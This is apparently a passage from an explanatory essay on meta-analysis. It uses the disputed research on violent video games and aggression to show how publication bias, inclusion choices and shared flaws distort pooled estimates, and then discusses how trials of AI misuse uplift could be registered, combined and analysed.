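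Those figures may themselves be too high. The blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* explains that the method's standard settings can shrink an effect twice. They treat small effects as more plausible in advance, so when data are weak, the method might estimate a true effect of 0.20 as 0.10. Averaging that estimate with models that fix the effect at zero could then halve it again, to 0.05. The post also notes that an average effect of zero can hide harm to some people and benefit to others.

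Each of these methods calculates what the average would be if a particular assumption about the missing results were right. None can recover the results themselves, so a meta-analysis should report several corrections and state the assumption behind each.

### Fifteen years of violent-game meta-analyses

Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010), in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, combined experiments, one-time surveys and longitudinal studies. They found significant effects on all six outcomes and concluded that violent games are "a causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour. In experiments that measured behaviour, the average effect was r = 0.21. They reported little evidence of publication bias.

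The psychologist Joseph Hilgard doubted this because the team had tested for bias only with trim-and-fill. In *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (2016), he applied newer corrections to the same data, and he published the full reanalysis with Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder in 2017. For experiments on aggressive behaviour, trim-and-fill estimated the effect at 0.18 and p-curve at 0.08. Across all the methods, the three researchers put the effect at no more than 0.15 and possibly as little as 0.02.

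The original team had also reported that better experiments found larger effects. Hilgard and his co-authors suggested that the way the team selected those experiments could explain this. Restricting the analysis to the experiments that the team had classed as "best practices" removed nearly all of the non-significant results and made the funnel plot lopsided.

The size of the effect determines whether the experiments could have detected it. To have an 80% chance of detecting r = 0.21 with a one-sided test, an experiment needs about 140 participants. It needs 960 to detect 0.08 and more than 15,000 to detect 0.02. Four out of five "best practices" experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

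Sven Kepes, Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson replied that selective publishing seemed to have damaged knowledge of the subject. But most of their corrections gave estimates close to the original, so they judged the original only modestly too high. Hilgard answered that some of those corrections, including trim-and-fill and an average of the five most precise studies, were unlikely to remove all the bias.

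Since every correction depends on guesswork, new preregistered experiments are better evidence than another reanalysis, and their results support Hilgard. In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) count perhaps 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent games, most of which found no effect. Hilgard objected to the experiments, which are the evidence that violent games cause aggression. He did not dispute that people who play them report more aggression in surveys.

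Other researchers changed the set of studies instead of the correction. Greitemeyer and Mügge (2014), in *Video games do affect social outcomes*, combined 98 studies with 36,965 participants and concluded that violent games increase aggression. Ferguson (2015), in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, used 101 studies of children and adolescents because most research had tested college students. He found r = 0.06 for aggression, which he called minimal, and publication bias in the aggression studies.

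Two further teams used only longitudinal studies. Prescott, Sargent and Hull's *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (2018) combined 24 of them, covering over 17,000 participants followed for between three months and four years. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with an effect size of about 0.11 after adjusting for earlier aggression and about 0.08 after adjusting for everything else the studies had measured. Drummond and colleagues preregistered their analysis of 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, and found an average effect of 0.059. In the ten studies that followed at least three of six recommended practices, the average was 0.012. Neither team found signs of publication bias.

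| Meta-analysis | Studies combined | Effect on aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Experiments on aggressive behaviour | 0.21 |
| Hilgard and co-authors | The same experiments | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Ferguson | Studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 24 longitudinal studies | 0.08 |
| Drummond and colleagues | 28 longitudinal samples | 0.059 |
| The same | The ten with the most recommended practices | 0.012 |

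### Where the disagreement comes from

The largest gap in the table, between 0.21 and the rest, arises partly because the studies measured different outcomes. There is no reason why the average effect on noise blasts a few minutes after a game should match the average effect on fights a year later. Anderson's and Hilgard's figures come from the same experiments and differ because of bias corrections.

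Researchers asking the same question can reach conflicting results because they choose to include different studies. The subtitle of *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* refers to 9,216 ways of performing one meta-analysis. The paper traces such conflicts in medicine back to the 1970s, when teams reached opposite conclusions about whether steroids cause stomach bleeding. Errors add to the problem. Lakens and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce 27 meta-analyses in which ten gave a noticeably different result, and one was later retracted. Another meta-analysis, on pain in cancer patients, counted the same 313 people three times.

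Critics have found similar faults in the research on violent games. Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey (2020), in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, struggled to reproduce the meta-analysis behind the association's statement on games. Some of the studies in it seemed to contain no relevant data, and many others were missing. Drummond and colleagues say that Prescott's team left out several longitudinal studies and reported some effects as larger than they were in the original papers, though they allow that the team may have obtained extra analyses from the original researchers.

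Despite the argument, the two longitudinal meta-analyses have similar estimates, 0.078 and 0.059. Their 95% confidence intervals (0.053 to 0.102 and 0.034 to 0.084) overlap for much of their length. Drummond and colleagues correctly describe the difference as a 43% reduction in explained variation, but in absolute terms the reduction is from 0.6% to 0.3%.

Their comparison of stronger and weaker studies is more informative. They count a study as having citation bias if it cites no research that contradicts its hypothesis.

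| Feature of the study | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Measure validated in clinics | −0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of game violence | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Cites at least one opposing result | 0.032 | 0.114 |

We would expect this pattern if flexible methods and researchers' hopes had inflated the effect. But these features weren't randomly assigned, so studies with and without them may differ in other ways that affect the results, just as gamers and non-gamers may. Only five studies used a clinically validated measure, and a questionnaire designed to detect serious disorders might miss a slight rise in pushing and shoving. Ferguson led the only two preregistered studies in the set, co-wrote the meta-analysis, and has long been sceptical of violent-game effects. The test of whether better practices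 went with smaller effects was preregistered, but the figure of 0.012 comes from an exploratory analysis.

Study features also overlap. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants and no significant effect among Hispanic ones. Drummond and colleagues reply that most of the studies of Hispanic participants came from Laredo, Texas, and used a well-validated measure of aggression. The apparent ethnic difference may therefore have come from the questionnaires used.

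The teams also disagree about how large an effect must be to matter. Drummond and colleagues preregistered r = 0.10 as their minimum. One reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2, and either choice could have changed the paper's main conclusion. Scientific American reported Ferguson's view that Prescott's result of 0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation in aggression, is too small to mean anything. Some psychologists treat effects as small as 0.05 as meaningful because they may build up over time, but Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer follow-ups.

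No single minimum value of r suits every outcome. If half of a population uses a product that doubles the risk of suicide, from 14 to 28 per 100,000 a year, the correlation between use and suicide is about 0.005. A reviewer who used a threshold of 0.10 would dismiss this effect, even though the product was causing half of its users' suicides. A minimum r may be sensible for questionnaire scores, but for rare and severe harms the threshold should be a number of deaths or injuries.

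### Agreement on a small effect, or on a shared flaw

The statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele think that the rival teams agree more than they realise. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to the average effect and whether it is significant. They prefer to estimate how the true effects vary between settings. If these follow a bell curve, then

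*share of true effects above q = 1 − Φ((q − average) / spread)*

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. They applied this approach to the conflicting meta-analyses and concluded from all of them that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

Drummond and colleagues' later figures fit that description. Among studies with a standardised measure of aggression, the average effect was 0.026 and the spread was 0.026, so about 84% of true effects would be above zero and almost none above 0.10. Among studies without one, the average effect was 0.113 and the spread was 0.038. Nearly all of those effects would be positive and 63% would exceed 0.10, but large effects would still be rare, with about 1% above 0.20.

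However, the calculation treats the measured effects as unbiased. If a flaw common to all the studies added 0.026 to each result, the true average in the first group would be zero and half of the true effects would be negative. Drummond and colleagues suspect flaws of this kind: participants who guess the hypothesis, the same person reporting both exposure and behaviour, and teenagers who give silly answers.

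It takes few silly answers to produce an effect of the size in dispute. Imagine a survey in which violent games and aggression are unrelated, except that one participant in 100 exaggerates both and scores three standard deviations above everyone else on each. The correlation is then

*r = (0.01 × 0.99 × 3²) / (1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 3²) ≈ 0.08*

Adjusting for earlier aggression would remove only part of this. If honest participants' aggression correlates at 0.5 between surveys and the same people exaggerate each time, about 0.04 remains. This flaw cannot explain results from studies where a parent or teacher reports the aggression, but few of the longitudinal studies used more than one respondent.

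Other flaws can make an effect look too small. An unreliable questionnaire usually weakens a correlation, and adjusting for too many variables can hide part of a real effect. The number of meta-analyses doesn't help to decide whether the estimates are too large or too small, because the meta-analyses share so many studies. Drummond and colleagues took most of their studies from Prescott's list, so the two results are far from independent.

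Mathur and VanderWeele's conclusion about the size of the average effect is therefore well supported, since every recent analysis puts it near or below 0.1. Their conclusion about its direction is less certain, because a shared bias of 0.03 would look the same as a true effect of 0.03. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* notes that they did not claim to have resolved the arguments about method. The continuing dispute over the Czech data suggests that more studies of the same kind won't resolve those arguments.

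### Why AI trials are harder to combine

Researchers know which way publication bias probably runs in studies of violent games. AI trials may go unpublished for reasons that would bias the evidence in opposite directions. A developer might withhold a trial that found large misuse uplift because the details could help an attacker, or because the result would be bad for business. A safety group that depends on public concern may have less reason to publish a trial that found no effect.

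Withholding the alarming trials could badly mislead a reader. If AI improves performance by d = 0.5 and every trial has 50 people per group, about 70% of trials will find a significant improvement. If developers withhold those trials, the rest will average d = 0.27, and none will be significant. The usual corrections for publication bias would not help. A selection model that assumed the missing trials were non-significant would lower the estimate further, and p-curve would have no significant results to analyse. Most corrections also need dozens of studies, and only a handful of uplift trials are public.

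Selective reporting can also occur within a published document. No journal requires developers to list every test in a system card or to use the same measure for each model. Anthropic, for example, counted fatal errors for Claude Mythos Preview but relied partly on experts' ratings for Mythos 5.1. There may be good reasons for each choice, but nobody can combine an error count with a rating of helpfulness to see whether uplift has grown. Because Amazon did not name the model in its trial, outsiders also can't compare the result with other tests of the same system.

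For harms to users, companies also control the raw data. Outside researchers could not update OpenAI's 2025 estimates of users in crisis without the company's permission to see the conversations. Researchers who hope to get access again may hesitate to ask questions the company would not welcome.

Johannes and colleagues (2022) argue that conclusions about violent games remain preliminary without accurate data on how people play, which games companies record automatically. In medicine, the data that reviewers have access to can change their conclusions. According to *Vibration of effects*, an earlier study found that the painkiller gabapentin could look effective or ineffective depending on whether reviewers used journal articles, the companies' full trial reports or individual patients' data.

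Even with every result available, averaging them might be a mistake. A fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that all trials measured the same underlying effect, would combine Active Site's pooled ratio of 1.42 for laboratory tasks with the 4.16 for computer-based problems into a ratio of about 2.8, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1 that contains neither original estimate. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives about 2.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but 2.5 is still not a good estimate for either laboratory or computer work.

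The models also change between trials. In a hypothetical set of four equally large trials, successive generations of a model multiply the success rate by 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The pooled ratio is about 1.4, which is too low for the model on sale now. A meta-regression, which fits a trend across the trials, would predict about 2.4 for the next generation. That is more useful to a regulator, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the trials differed only in the model.

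### Preventing the bias

Because corrections work so poorly, it is better to ensure from the start that every result is published. **Registered reports**, like the study of British teenagers' games, do this for individual studies. But the journal can take months to review the plan, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A journal could avoid this delay by approving a standing protocol once and letting the team repeat it with each new model. The protocol would fix the task, the scoring and the group sizes, and the journal would publish every round. A separate reviewer with security clearance could check any details too dangerous to print.

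Preregistering the meta-analysis also helps. Lakens and colleagues also recommend that two people extract the numbers independently and that the team publish all of its data, with a quotation from each paper to show where a number came from. Critics can then change an inclusion rule and see how it affects the result without having to rebuild the whole analysis, which Ferguson and his colleagues tried to do.

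**A trusted third party** could hold the results of trials that companies won't publish. A developer would deposit its plan with a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute before recruiting anyone, and the full results afterwards. The institute would publish at least the number of trials and each trial's model, group sizes and estimated effect, while keeping dangerous methods secret. If even the effect were too sensitive to publish, the number of trials would still be useful. Suppose developers registered 12 trials and published five, with an average uplift of one percentage point. Readers would know from the register that seven results were missing. If each of those could be anywhere from zero to ten points, the average for all 12 would lie between 0.4 and 6.3 points.

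This system would depend on developers registering their trials. A company could call an unwelcome trial a pilot and leave it out of the register, or a government could suppress a result to protect a favored domestic company. Regulators could reduce the first problem by refusing to consider any trial that the developer had not registered in advance. An independent auditor with access to the register and the companies' spending records would help with both problems.

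With a shared protocol, researchers can plan to combine their trials before running them. Eight uplift studies of the median size (110 people) could together detect a rise in completion from 5% to 10% if they used the same task, the same tools for the control group and the same definition of success. The researchers would also need to agree to pool their data whatever the individual results.

A shared protocol could deal with changing models by giving an extra group in every trial the same downloadable model, which no company can update if researchers keep a copy of its weights. In one trial, 8% of students might succeed with this reference model and 12% with a new model. In a later trial of biology graduates, the rates might be 16% with the reference model and 32% with a newer one. Comparing 12% with 32% would mix the effect of better models with the effect of better participants. Compared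 with the reference model in the same trial, the first new model multiplied the success rate by 1.5 and the second by 2. This comparison still assumes that students and graduates gain equally from a better model, which a trial that included both could check.

**Several teams can analyse the same data** to show how much a result depends on the analyst. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Most of the analyses were defensible, so a reader who saw only one would have been too confident in its result.

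An AI company could let five teams analyse the same conversations on a secure server, linked to hospital records for users who had agreed. An outside body should select the teams so that the company can't choose sympathetic analysts, and the teams should submit their plans before they see which users came to harm. If all five found a similar effect, the choice of method would be unlikely to explain it, though all five could still be wrong because of a flaw in the data.

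**Joint studies by opponents** address a problem the other remedies don't: each side can reject the other's design after seeing the result. Opponents agree in advance on the outcome to measure, the analysis and what each would conclude from every possible finding. Hilgard called for a preregistered collaboration of this kind in 2016. He later announced plans for one with Douglas Gentile, a psychologist whose research supports violent-game effects, and said he would have to admit error if they found an effect. They do not appear to have published a result.

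Such projects are slow, and the partners may never agree on a design. Even a failed attempt can be useful, because it forces them to identify what they disagree about. A biosecurity researcher who thinks AI already endangers the public and a company scientist who doesn't might both accept a laboratory trial of people with a biology degree, then find that a rise of two percentage points would alarm one of them, while the other would need to see ten. More meta-analyses would not have resolved that disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.
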